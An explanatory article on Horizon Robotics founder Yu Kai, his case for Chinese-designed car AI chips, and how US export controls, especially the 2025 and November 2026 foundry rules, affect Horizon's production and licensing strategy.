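# Yu Kai on China's AI chip self-reliance and US export controls

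## Yu Kai, Horizon Robotics and US chip rules up to 2025

Yu Kai is a Chinese machine-learning researcher who in 2015 founded Horizon Robotics, a Beijing company that designs AI chips for cars. He studied engineering at Nanjing University, took a doctorate in computer science at the University of Munich and worked at Microsoft, Siemens and NEC, according to the World Economic Forum's *Yu Kai*. From April 2012 to June 2015 he led research and development at the search company Baidu, where he launched an autonomous-driving project in 2013. He also founded Baidu's Institute of Deep Learning, the first AI laboratory in Chinese industry, according to Caproasia's *Horizon Robotics Dr Yu Kai*. Caixin's *Smart Driving Startup Horizon Robotics Seeks Hong Kong Listing* (2024) gives him a lower rank at Baidu, deputy research chief.

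Horizon is a fabless company, meaning that it designs chips but depends on foreign factories to make them. Its Journey processors run assisted driving, which ranges from simple driver aids to steering through city traffic under the driver's supervision. In 2025 it shipped 4.01 million of these processors and had revenue of 3.76 billion yuan, according to Horizon Robotics' *Annual Report 2025*. Just over half of that revenue came from licences and services, and 43 per cent came from products. Horizon spent 5.15 billion yuan on research and development, more than its revenue, and made an operating loss of 3.34 billion yuan. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 24 October 2024, after an offering that raised $696 million. The listed parent is a Cayman Islands company, but the US rules described below classify it by its head office, which is in Beijing.

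### Designers and foundries

A foundry is a factory that makes chips designed by other companies. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest, and Samsung in South Korea runs another. The designer sends a file describing the circuit's layout, and the foundry builds the circuit in layers on a silicon wafer. The wafer is then cut into individual pieces of silicon called dies, and either the foundry or a separate packaging company seals one or more dies into a package. The designer knows what the chip can do, but the foundry knows for certain only how it made the chip and how big it is. Much of the 2025 rule deals with this limit on what the foundry knows.

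Foundries name their processes in nanometres. The number once described a physical dimension and is now closer to a generation label. A process with a smaller number, such as 7 rather than 16 nanometres, still packs more transistors into each square millimetre and generally uses less electricity per calculation. Car chips have to do a lot of arithmetic without overheating or draining the battery, so their designers want advanced processes for much the same reasons as phone makers do. At around 16 or 14 nanometres, the leading foundries also switched from flat transistors to ones that stand up from the surface like fins, which are termed "non-planar" in US rules.

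Being able to design such chips in China therefore does not make the country self-reliant in manufacturing them. US policy has targeted manufacturing. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, has restricted sales to China of the machines that advanced chip factories need. *当交易遇见管制（3）* (李, 资 and 高, 2024), a guide from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, notes that American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers dominate the market for this equipment and that China has few substitutes.

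### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

US controls on chips themselves govern both the sale of finished AI chips to China, such as Nvidia's data-centre processors, and the manufacture of chips for Chinese designers by companies such as TSMC. Horizon's products depend on such manufacturing. Both controls use the same entry on the US control list, 3A090, which covers advanced computing chips, and this is how a policy about data centres came to affect car chips.

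The foreign direct product rule lets BIS regulate a factory in Taiwan. A chip made abroad can fall under US export law, even if it never enters the United States, if the foundry makes it with certain American technology or software, or in a plant that is itself a product of them. 李 and colleagues give the example of a Japanese company that makes a 3A090 chip on equipment derived from controlled American software. The company needs a US licence if it knows that the chip is going to China.

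On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence to export chips above a set performance level to China. Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the standard processors for training large AI models, exceeded that level. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, which had the same computing power but moved data between chips slowly enough to fall outside the 2022 rule.

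BIS closed that gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped data-transfer speed from the definition and added performance density, computing performance divided by the area of the die. It also extended the licence requirement to companies with a head office or ultimate parent in China, wherever they operate, and adopted a presumption of denial for them, meaning it would refuse an application unless the applicant could justify approval. BIS put 13 Chinese organisations involved in advanced chip development on its Entity List, a register of organisations that exporters may supply only under licence, and the listing covered chips made abroad. It also told foundries to treat a design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors, as a warning sign.

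The measure at the centre of the 2023 definition is total processing performance, or TPP. BIS restates the formula in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Federal Register text of its later foundry rule:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a neural network does. The industry counts it as two operations, hence the 2, and so 2 × MacTOPS normally equals the TOPS (trillions of operations per second) in a chip's brochure. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. In practice, then, TPP is advertised speed times bit length:

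- 600 TOPS at 8 bits: 600 × 8 = 4,800
- 300 teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second) at 16 bits: 300 × 16 = 4,800

If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Some makers advertise a faster "sparse" speed, which relies on skipping zeros in the data; BIS uses the ordinary dense figure. The 2023 thresholds look like this:

| Tier of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
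|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

*地平线蔚来接连发声，国产智驾芯片怎么了？* (2026), published on the Chinese portal 网易, reports that Horizon's current Journey 6 family runs from 10 to 560 TOPS. If the top figure is dense 8-bit speed, it converts to a TPP of 4,480, about 7 per cent under the 4,800 line. If it is a sparse figure, the true TPP is lower. A chip with a TPP of 4,480 would still fall in the upper tier if its die were smaller than about 757 square millimetres, a very large size for a chip, because its TPP is well over 1,600 and its density would reach 5.92.

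In the same October 2023 rule, BIS added an exclusion that keeps such a chip out of the advanced-chip category. The exclusion covers a chip that has a TPP below 4,800 and that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres. It does not depend on the manufacturing process, so a 5-nanometre car chip is excluded on the same terms as a 28-nanometre one. A car chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more does fall into the category, although an exporter who notifies BIS in advance may still be able to use a licence exception.

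The US has since tightened and then loosened its control on finished chips. In April 2025 the US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 thresholds (段, 蒋 and colleagues, 2025, *AI 管制前沿*). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's much stronger H200 and comparable chips. Neither change gave Chinese chip designers easier access to foundries.

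### The foundry presumption of January 2025

Under the rules as written, a car chip below 4,800 TPP was not subject to the advanced-chip controls. A BIS rule that took effect on 16 January 2025 changed who has to show that a chip falls outside those controls, and how. Foundries had to comply from 31 January.

The presumption covers every logic chip (one that computes rather than stores data) made on a process of 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export or hand over such a chip, it must presume that the chip belongs in the upper tier of 3A090 and that it is "designed or marketed for datacenters". The second part hurts car-chip designers because it removes the exclusion that would otherwise apply. Unless the foundry can rebut the presumption, it must meet the same licence requirements for a lane-keeping processor as for an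 AI accelerator. The presumption binds only foundries and packaging companies, not a carmaker that resells or ships the finished part.

BIS had concluded that chip designers trying to evade the controls may lie about performance, and that a foundry would have difficulty detecting this. The foundry's contract may forbid it to study the design file, and even with the file it may struggle to work out how fast the chip will run. A customer can also order a modest-looking die and have another company package it into something more powerful. The 50-billion-transistor warning sign missed some smaller designs that could still exceed the performance limits. BIS wrote that the risk "is not hypothetical" and pointed to persistent evasion through intermediaries and shell companies. On the day it released the rule, it also added 16 companies to the Entity List, including the Chinese chip designer Sophgo,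 according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025).

BIS therefore turned to things that a factory can check for itself, namely the process and the number of transistors. A foundry or packaging company can rebut the presumption by any one of these routes:

- **A trusted designer's word.** An "approved" or "authorized" designer supplies a datasheet or other statement of TPP and performance density showing that the chip is outside the upper tier. BIS began with 33 approved companies, including Nvidia, Qualcomm and Tesla. Authorized designers have their head offices in Taiwan or in certain countries friendly to the United States, and agree to extra reporting; from 13 April 2026 they also have to apply for approved status, and the interim status lapses 180 days after they apply.
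- **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and a group of restricted countries that includes China, and attests that the finished package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **Packaging by an approved company.** A packaging company on a second BIS list, which includes ASE, Amkor, TSMC and Samsung, does the work and attests to the same count.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit on the two packaging routes rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The published text gives no separate figure for 2028.

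BIS tells the foundry to estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the maximum number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre. If that maximum is 90 million, a die of 300 square millimetres counts as 27 billion transistors and passes, while one of 350 counts as 31.5 billion and fails. Real designs rarely reach the maximum, so in close cases the foundry may instead estimate the count from the design file. It must add together all the advanced dies in a package, so two dies of 20 billion each count as 40 billion. This prevents designers from passing by splitting a large processor into smaller dies.

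No company with a head office or ultimate parent in China can become an approved or authorized designer. BIS says this is because such firms might come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. Horizon's registration in the Cayman Islands does not exempt it. It needs a third party to confirm its chips' transistor counts, while Nvidia, which sells to the same carmakers, can vouch for its own car chip with a datasheet.

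For small and medium-sized chips, this was more a nuisance than a barrier. BIS expected the whole rule to produce only 375 additional licence applications a year. Large car chips are harder to clear, because transistor count only roughly tracks AI performance. A driving processor also carries general-purpose cores, image-processing circuits and on-chip memory, which use transistors but add little to TPP, so it can exceed 30 billion transistors with a TPP below 4,800. Its designer then needs either an export licence or a formal BIS ruling on the chip's control category. 网易 describes 16 nanometres as the point where a foundry has to start checking, rather than as a ban. That is a fair reading of the 2025 text, but in November 2026 BIS closed both packaging routes to Chinese designers.

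In the same week of January 2025, BIS also issued a rule on connected vehicles. It bans Chinese-controlled automated-driving and connectivity software from new passenger cars in the United States from model year 2027, and Chinese-controlled connectivity hardware from model year 2030. *山雨欲来* (段, 王 and 左, 2025) explains that the ban on automated-driving software starts at level 3 of the industry's automation scale, where the car drives itself, so it does not cover ordinary driver assistance.

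## 2015 to October 2026: Yu's case for Chinese-designed car chips

Yu first argued on engineering grounds that AI needs its own processors and that the company that writes the algorithms should design them. He seldom argued from national self-reliance, and when he did, he meant self-reliance in chip design. Nearly everything he has said on the subject also helps sell Horizon's products, so the company's sales and suppliers are a better test of his claims than his confidence.

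### Chips and algorithms from one company

Yu wanted Baidu to build AI chips, but its leaders thought hardware too great a burden. Pandaily's *Inside Horizon Robotics' Shanghai Launch and the Road Ahead*, written by a journalist who first met Yu in 2014, reports that this disagreement was the main reason he left the company in 2015. In an early interview, published in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese start-up on track to deliver artificial intelligence-on-a-chip*, Yu said that general processors were too slow for AI and that a dedicated chip would be much faster.

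A general processor has to run any program, so it uses much of its silicon and power to fetch and schedule instructions. A neural network's multiply-and-add steps come in an order known in advance, so a chip built for them can give more of its area to arithmetic and keep the data close by. If the same company also designs the network, it can choose calculations that suit the chip and leave out circuits the network never uses. Horizon calls its processor block for this work the BPU, or brain processing unit.

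None of this required the chip to be Chinese. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* (2017), Yu called Horizon a global company based in China, and more a software business than a chip company. He also described a very close collaboration with Intel, whose investment arm led a $100 million funding round for Horizon later that year. His targets then were cars, homes and cities. In chinastory.cn's *iAsk Leaders* (2019), he said he put cars first because driving might be the hardest robot application and took up a large part of people's lives.

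He came closest to a national argument in January 2019. In Jiemian's *余凯:中国市场永远存在着不可思议的泡沫* (2019), he complained that the Chinese had built their house on someone else's foundation, which left it shaky, and said he wanted to make China's own AI chips. He said a proper understanding of AI chips and of how to combine hardware with software was missing, but did not mention factories.

Yu gave a fuller version of the engineering argument at a product launch in April 2025, which Laoyaoba reported. He argued that a loose fit between chip and software matters little in phones and PCs because they have more computing power than their users need, while cars have none to spare. He also described driving as one enormously complex task rather than a platform for many apps. Until cars can drive themselves everywhere, he expects companies that design hardware and software together to do better.

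Pandaily offers some evidence for this, citing a benchmark in which Horizon's Journey 5, rated at 128 TOPS, processed more images per second than Nvidia's 254-TOPS Orin. A single unnamed image-recognition test is weak evidence, but the result is plausible because a chip approaches its peak speed only when its arithmetic units are kept busy. The drawback is that a chip takes years to develop, and the algorithms may change in the meantime. Driving software has gone through several generations of neural network in a few years. Nvidia's more general hardware, with programming tools that developers already know, offers some protection against guessing wrong about future algorithms.

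### From small chips to large ones

Yu describes Horizon's strategy as "encircling the cities from the countryside", Mao Zedong's phrase for how to win a revolution. The countryside stands for cheap chips for simple driver aids, and the cities stand for the powerful processors that steer cars through city traffic. He used the comparison at a car-industry forum in Chongqing in June 2026, and again that September.

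Horizon's early chips were modest. *The Combination Of Algorithm And Chip* (Feng, 2018) described a first-generation Journey chip that was made on a 40-nanometre process, drew 1.5 watts and could handle collision and lane-departure warnings. Journey 2 followed in 2019 with about 4 or 5 TOPS. Horizon's breakthrough came in late 2020, when the carmaker Li Auto needed to replace its supplier, Mobileye, at short notice. By May 2021 Li Auto was sending out a software update that ran on Horizon's chips.

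Yu's strategy was less consistent than it looks in retrospect. Horizon pursued homes and shops as well as cars until 2019, when Yu closed the non-car business. Pandaily describes that business as the company's only profitable line. He also did not always present high computing power as the goal. In 42how's *What is the extent of Horizon's ambition*, an interview from April 2021, he said that Horizon would never chase 1,000 TOPS as Nvidia did, that comparing such figures was misleading, and that a few hundred would be enough for level 4, where a car drives itself within set limits. The 560-TOPS Journey 6P fits that estimate. But according to Sina's *地平线CEO余凯：J7会是全球最强悍自动驾驶芯片* (2026), Yu promised on the social network Weibo in August 2026 that the next chip, Journey 7, would be the most powerful driving chip in the world, which fits less well with what he said in 2021.

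His sales forecasts have been optimistic too. In December 2020 he expected Horizon's processors to be in at least 5 million vehicles in 2023, according to AutoTechInsight's *Horizon Robotics CEO expects at least 5 million vehicles*. If he meant sales in that year, Horizon missed by a wide margin, since even its 2025 shipments were below 5 million. If he meant a running total, he was much closer, since total shipments had passed 2.8 million by April 2023 and 8 million by April 2025. The total reached 15 million chips in September 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Black Sesame, Horizon Robotics unveil China's smart driving chip race* (2026), but the number of cars was a little over 8 million.

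### China as the place to compete

In 2017 Yu argued that a company able to win in China could win anywhere. By April 2023 he had narrowed his plan to the Chinese market. He told Zhou and Cai in *Yu Kai from Horizon Robotics* that Horizon had to put all its effort there because China had more than 100 car brands, consumers willing to try new technology and the best competitors in the world.

Yu valued China as an open market and wanted to help foreign companies succeed there, which is close to the opposite of a case for protection. The previous October, Volkswagen had agreed to invest about $1 billion in Horizon and to form a joint venture with it, in which Volkswagen would hold 60 per cent. The focus on China did not last either, and by September 2026 Horizon had orders for more than 20 million units overseas.

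Yu has said little on record about the US-China trade conflict. In a Bloomberg television interview in March 2019, summarised by EqualOcean, he responded to worries about the dispute by saying that China was becoming more open to foreign capital and companies. During the 2021 car-chip shortage, he assured customers that Horizon had enough chips. In September 2022, after Washington first restricted Nvidia's A100, the strongest statement came from a product architect at Baidu, Horizon's partner, who said that everything would eventually have to be domestic. Huanqiu's report of that remark quoted Horizon's co-founder Huang Chang rather than Yu, and Huang talked about Journey 5's performance for its price and power use. Direct comments by Yu on the 2022 and 2023 controls, or on the official goal of domestic substitution (国产替代), are hard to find.

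Other people made that case for him. Pandaily reported that Chinese carmakers had grown wary of relying on foreign chips and saw a domestic supplier as safer. Their worry was reasonable in Nvidia's case, but Horizon also needed a foreign foundry, and the January 2025 rule put it at a disadvantage to Nvidia in using one.

### The contest with Nvidia

Horizon entered the high end of the market in April 2025 with the Journey 6P and HSD, a city-street driving system that runs on the chip. The 6P is rated at 560 TOPS, more than twice the rating of Nvidia's Orin, then the usual choice for expensive Chinese cars, but well short of the 1,000 or more that Nvidia advertised for Orin's successor, Thor.

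A year later Horizon launched the Starry 6P, a 5-nanometre chip with 650 TOPS that runs both the driving system and the cabin's screens and voice assistant. Carmakers usually buy separate computers for these, each with its own memory. Caixin's *Horizon Robotics Unveils 5-Nanometer Integrated Auto Chip* (2026) reports that the chip needs 40 gigabytes of memory instead of 64 and saves about 5,000 yuan a car. Yu estimated the saving that June at 2,000 to 4,000 yuan. The chip competes with Nvidia and with Qualcomm, the main supplier of cabin processors. In June Horizon planned to begin mass production of the Starry 6P in the third quarter, and in September it scheduled its Starry-based system for the fourth quarter.

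On 5 September 2026 Yu told a business forum that Horizon was second only to Nvidia in high-compute driving chips and aimed to overtake it in China in 2027, according to Yicai's *地平线余凯放话* (2026). Asked ten days later when Horizon would pass Nvidia, he said people should care less about who was surpassing whom, then repeated the target and called Horizon "roughly second" for the year, according to Gasgoo's *Yu Kai on the Next Round of Intelligent Driving* (2026).

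The published market shares measure different things. The 2023 figures below come from a speech by Yu covered in China Daily's *Horizon takes on global giants in smart vehicle solutions* (2024). The figure for basic assistance comes from another of his speeches, covered in Gasgoo's *Smart EV 2026* (2026). Horizon published the other figures. "Navigation" means that the car follows a route by itself, changing lanes and taking exits, while the driver supervises. City navigation also covers junctions and ordinary streets.

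| Period | Market | Horizon | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Navigation systems | 35.5%, second | 48.9% |
| 2024 | All driving-assistance computing, Chinese-brand cars | 33.97%, first | not given |
| April 2026 | Basic (level 2) assistance | near 50%, first | not given |
| 2026 | All driving chips, Chinese-brand cars | 31.94%, first | 29.38% |
| First half of 2026 | Chips for city navigation, Chinese-brand cars | 22.82%, second | not given |

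Horizon leads the overall market narrowly, and its share there has fallen by two percentage points since 2024. Its share is largest in the cheapest kind of system. Its share of city navigation has risen by nearly five points since 2025, but that figure doesn't measure high-compute chips, because Horizon also sells city navigation on the Journey 6M, a 128-TOPS chip, for cars costing around 100,000 yuan. No published market share directly supports Yu's claim to second place in high-compute chips.

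Outside evidence tends to support Yu on Horizon's rank but is less informative about the gap. Li (2026), in *China ADAS chipmaker Horizon Robotics faces BYD test after No. 2 climb*, also ranks Horizon second in China among suppliers of chips for the central computers that handle driving. A 2023 ranking by the Chinese research firm Gaogong placed it fourth, behind Tesla, Nvidia and Mobileye, but that ranking counted every car sold in China, including Teslas with Tesla's own chips.

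Overtaking Nvidia in 2027 would be a big step for Horizon. Yu expected HSD to ship about 400,000 units in 2026, equal to a tenth of all the processors Horizon shipped in 2025. Journey 7 is not due until 2027, and Horizon would have to win customers such as BYD, Geely, Xiaomi, Great Wall and SAIC, which have already signed up for Nvidia's Thor.

Horizon can probably afford to keep trying for a while. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 rose 32.9 per cent to 2.055 billion yuan, with a gross margin of 66 per cent, according to 快科技's *叫板英伟达！* (2026). It also reported a profit of 3.784 billion yuan, but that is more than its revenue, so most of it must have come from something other than selling chips and software. Yu told shareholders in June that he would keep spending heavily on research until cars fully drive themselves, as long as the balance sheet stayed healthy.

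### Licensing, and carmakers that design their own chips

Some of Horizon's best potential customers would rather design their own chips than buy finished ones. Li Auto, which gave Horizon its breakthrough, moved to Nvidia's Orin for the high-end versions of its later models and then began designing its own processor. Nio, Xpeng and BYD are also designing chips. By mid-2026 this trend was worrying Horizon's investors, and the company's share price had fallen.

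Yu answered at the Chongqing forum that these carmakers and Horizon both wanted to make domestic chips the mainstream choice in smart cars, according to 网通社's *地平线余凯* (2026). He also called in-house design a temporary phase. He predicted that 80 per cent of the market would return to specialist suppliers as they improved, Gasgoo's *Horizon Robotics* reported. The two replies are in tension, because if Yu's prediction is right, most of his allies in the domestic-chip cause will eventually stop designing their own chips and buy from a supplier such as Horizon.

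Yu uses licensing to earn money from those that don't. He sums up Horizon's two business models as "Wintel + AA", according to Gasgoo's *HSD, IP Licensing, Cockpit-Driving Fusion* (2026). In the "Wintel" model, named after Microsoft Windows and Intel, Horizon designs the whole chip, orders it from a foundry and sells it with software. "AA" stands for Arm and Android. Arm, a British company, licenses processor designs that other firms build into their own chips, and Android is Google's operating system, which phone makers adapt to their own models.

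Under "AA", a carmaker receives the BPU design and algorithms and software that it can develop further. To make a complete chip, it still has to combine the BPU with general-purpose cores, memory connections and camera inputs, using either its own engineers or a hired design firm. The carmaker owns the finished chip and has to arrange for a foundry to make it. Horizon collects an upfront fee and a royalty on each chip produced. At the shareholder meeting on 10 June 2026, Yu put the gross margin on this business above 90 per cent, according to DoNews's *地平线股东大会* (2026).

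That meeting is also the earliest dated public use of the "Arm + Android" label that can be traced, although Yu said then that Horizon had always followed the model. In 2018 Feng had reported an ambition to build the "Android of Robotics", but that meant a common AI system for many devices, not licensing chip designs to carmakers. The business predates the label, since Horizon already had large licence and service revenue in 2025, though that revenue covers more than BPU designs.

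A licence also ties the carmaker to Horizon's software, because driving algorithms have to fit the processor they run on. Yu also argued by comparison with phones. He said that Samsung and Huawei do not use their own processors in every phone they sell, and that in-house chips account for only about 30 per cent of the phone market.

The comparison holds for small carmakers. Designing an advanced chip costs roughly the same whether a company sells a hundred thousand cars or several million, so they have good reason to buy. But the biggest carmakers, which would give Horizon the most volume, can afford to design their own. Yu's original argument that chips and algorithms belong together also works against him, because it gives a carmaker that writes its own driving software a good reason to design its own chip, as Tesla did. Li therefore treats the relationship with BYD as Horizon's next big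 test.

### Designed in China, made elsewhere

Horizon has a strong claim to self-reliance in design. It developed its chips' AI block (the BPU), the tools that translate neural networks into instructions for it, and a complete driving system. But the general-purpose part of its Journey 5 chip consists of eight Arm Cortex-A55 cores, as 42how noted when the chip came out in 2021. Designers of advanced chips also depend on software to lay out and check their circuits, and the leading suppliers are Siemens and two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence.

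Manufacturing is the larger gap. Pandaily reports that TSMC is Horizon's foundry and makes the Journey 6P on a 16-nanometre process. In 2021, however, Horizon planned to use 7 nanometres for the Journey 6 generation, which seems more likely because a 16-nanometre chip this fast would have to be very large. Pandaily also considered 16 nanometres too old to attract US restrictions, but the January 2025 presumption applies to both processes. Caixin's summary of the Starry launch calls that chip "China-made", but "Chinese-designed" would be accurate.

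Yu's move from basic to more advanced chips increased this dependence. Chinese foundries could make 40-nanometre chips like the first Journey, but they are much further behind at 5 nanometres, the process Horizon needed by 2026 to compete with Nvidia and Qualcomm. Licensing doesn't remove the problem, because a Chinese carmaker that builds a BPU into its own advanced chip needs the same kind of foundry.

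Pandaily suggested that Horizon could turn to Chinese factories if US rules tightened. Engineers fit a chip's layout to one foundry's process, so to switch, Horizon would have to redo much of that work, make test chips and repeat the automotive safety and reliability checks. On an older process, the new chip would probably also be larger, slower or hotter than the one it replaced.

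## November and December 2026: the new US foundry rule and Yu's response

On 16 November 2026 BIS filed a rule directed mainly at Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres abroad, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop customers from using remote access to get round the controls on chip shipments, and did not mention foundries or cars. Most of the rule fits that description. An exporter now needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with a head office or parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That limit equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, each with a TPP of about 15,800.

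A shorter part of the rule deals with foundries, and that is the part that affects Horizon.

### Fewer ways to clear a chip

Under the foundry presumption of January 2025, Chinese designers could still get smaller chips cleared if the foundry or an approved packaging company attested to the transistor count. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the new rule, reduces the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in certain countries. The South Korean newspaper Electronic Times (2026) reports that BIS closed both transistor-count routes to any designer based in China or with its ultimate parent there. BIS also closed them to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The newspaper says this is meant to stop Chinese-owned front companies in South-East Asia from ordering AI chips in pieces small enough to pass.

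That leaves the word of an approved or authorized designer, a status that no Chinese company can obtain.

BIS did not change the limit of 4,800 TPP for car chips. According to 网易, the US narrowed the ways of proving that a chip is not controlled. The effect is oddest for small chips. The weakest Journey 6 chip, at 10 TOPS, has a TPP of about 80, less than 2 per cent of the limit. But a foundry that makes it at 16 nanometres or below must treat it as a data-centre processor until BIS rules otherwise.

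A Chinese designer therefore needs a document from the US government. It can ask for a classification ruling, known as a CCATS, which states a chip's control category. If the ruling puts the chip outside the controlled category, the foundry can proceed. Otherwise, someone has to obtain an export licence. According to 网易, the licence requirement applies to a controlled chip from an unapproved designer wherever the foundry sends it, so delivering the chips to a third country doesn't avoid it.

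The rule is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS accepts comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster describes a conditional 30-day allowance for some shipments that were already in transit.

### TSMC and Samsung stop orders

The foundries reacted within days. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC had given instructions to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US export licence (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, Reuters report in The Straits Times, 2026). TSMC would generally offer these customers only its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. It would also examine their parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in Taiwan, Europe or the United States. TSMC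 itself said only that it would comply with the rules as applicable.

Samsung told some Chinese customers that it would pause deliveries of certain processors while it applied for licences, Caixin reported on 23 November.

TSMC had particular reason to be careful. In 2024 analysts found that a Huawei AI processor contained a chip TSMC had made for the Chinese designer Sophgo, although US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. A foundry that ships a controlled chip by mistake faces US penalties, so it will probably wait for the paperwork even when it believes the customer. If the chip turns out to be harmless, the foundry has lost only a few months' revenue from that customer.

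None of these reports names Horizon as a customer whose orders were stopped. Yu's own account makes it fairly clear that some were.

### Yu's post of 1 December

Yu replied in a Weibo post, which 杨 (2026) reproduced in full in *地平线创始人余凯回应 BIS 新规影响*. He wrote that the rule had kept him rather busy and that his priority was to protect customers' production. He said Horizon had four months' supply of some chips and six months' of others, and that a few were still shipping, so there was no general shortage. He added that some of Horizon's applications to BIS had reached the last step and others were under way.

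He expected them to succeed because, he wrote, Horizon's chips fall far short of the large data-centre AI chips that BIS intends to restrict. He described the review as just a matter of going through the process and said all the approvals would arrive within one to three months. Gasgoo's *Horizon Robotics' Yu Kai Responds to BIS New Rules* (2026) translates his phrase 比较乐观 as "cautiously optimistic", though "fairly optimistic" is closer, and omits the word "all" before "approvals".

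For the longer term he pointed to the licensing model, which lets customers choose their own foundry.

Yu did not criticise the rule or the US government, and he made no appeal to national self-reliance. He was writing to carmakers and investors who wanted to know whether the chips would arrive, and he had applications pending with the agency he would have been criticising. China's government, by contrast, warned Washington of retaliation.

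### Far below an H100, close to the legal line

Yu compared his chips with data-centre chips, but the law compares them with a fixed number. The two comparisons give different answers.

The 4,800 threshold equals 600 dense TOPS at 8 bits. It is unclear whether Horizon advertises dense speeds or sparse ones, which are usually twice as high, so the table gives both possibilities.

| Chip | Advertised 8-bit speed | TPP if dense | TPP if sparse (half counts) |
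|---|---|---|---|
| Journey 6M | 128 TOPS | 1,024 | 512 |
| Journey 6P | 560 TOPS | 4,480 | 2,240 |
| Starry 6P | 650 TOPS | 5,200 | 2,600 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 TOPS (dense) | 15,832 | – |

Yu's comparison holds in either case. Even on the less favourable reading, the Starry 6P has a third of the H100's TPP. It also lacks the H100's high-bandwidth memory, which TPP does not measure but which matters a great deal for training large models.

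But the legal threshold is only 30 per cent of an H100's TPP. BIS set it to catch the A100, Nvidia's 2020 data-centre chip, which has a TPP of 4,992. If Horizon's figures are for dense computation, the Journey 6P is just below the threshold, while the Starry 6P exceeds it and is slightly above the A100. Horizon's foundry would then need a licence or a licence exception for the Starry 6P, even if BIS accepts that it is a car chip. If the figures are for sparse computation, both chips are well below the threshold.

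The problem gets worse with each generation. Horizon has to beat Nvidia's Thor to keep Yu's promise for Journey 7. It will be hard to do that by a clear margin while staying below 600 dense TOPS, so the argument that Horizon's products are far from what BIS restricts may not hold for chips after the current generation.

Yu thinks the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is targeting data-centre chips, which fits most of the rule. But BIS gave the foundry part a broader purpose, to provide "critical oversight over companies headquartered in certain countries" that use advanced factories elsewhere. Since 2025, BIS has also declined to trust a low figure on a Chinese designer's datasheet. The review is therefore more than a formality, though it could still go smoothly, and certainly should for a 10-TOPS chip.

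### How long the stock lasts

Two other Chinese companies have been through a US review with advanced driving chips, and both came out with what they needed.

Nio's NX9031 is a 5-nanometre processor with more than 50 billion transistors. It was too large for the transistor-count routes even under the 2025 rule, so the November change did not close any route that had been open to it. 网易 reports that Nio began the compliance work while still designing the chip and completed the design in July 2024. On the same day as Yu's post, Nio's founder, William Li, told investors that the company had a formal classification ruling and that production and supply were going to plan. The continued production suggests that the ruling was in Nio's favour.

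The process was slower for Black Sesame, a smaller rival of Horizon. After a US review of almost a year, it announced on 4 January 2026 that its 7-nanometre A2000 had passed and that it could sell the chip worldwide.

Yu's one to three months is reasonable under US regulations, which give BIS 14 days to answer a classification request and 90 days to settle a licence application. But BIS can pause the count while it waits for information, and Black Sesame's case shows how long the whole process can take. The queue has probably grown too, because every new Chinese design at 16 nanometres or below now needs a decision from BIS. BIS may also refuse. Caixin reported in a headline on 20 November that the US had accepted applications to export 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies and approved only 879,000. Those were export applications, not requests to classify a car chip, so the approval rate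 is a poor guide to Horizon's chances, but it is a reason not to assume that a pending application will be granted.

How soon chips arrive after approval also depends on whether TSMC has already made them. It can ship finished chips at once, but new wafers take about three months on an advanced process, plus time for packaging and testing. The table counts from 1 December and shows how long Horizon would be without a given chip, assuming customers keep using it at the present rate.

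| Approval takes | Four-month stock, chips waiting | Four-month stock, new wafers | Six-month stock, chips waiting | Six-month stock, new wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | no gap | 2 months | no gap | no gap |
| 6 months | 2 months | 5 months | no gap | 3 months |
| 12 months | 8 months | 11 months | 6 months | 9 months |

Even Yu's upper estimate leaves little time. For a chip with four months' stock and nothing waiting at the foundry, approval has to come by about the end of December to avoid a shortage. If it comes at the end of February, production lines will run short in April and May. A review as long as Black Sesame's would leave every affected chip out of stock for at least half a year. As a rough guide to the scale, Horizon shipped about 330,000 processors a month in 2025, though some were older chips made on processes that the rule does not cover.

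Some of Horizon's applications should do better than this. Horizon must have filed well before the rule took effect for an application to have reached the last step twelve days after it. That application was presumably for a chip that was already too large to pass on a transistor count. Chips that needed no ruling until November may be harder cases.

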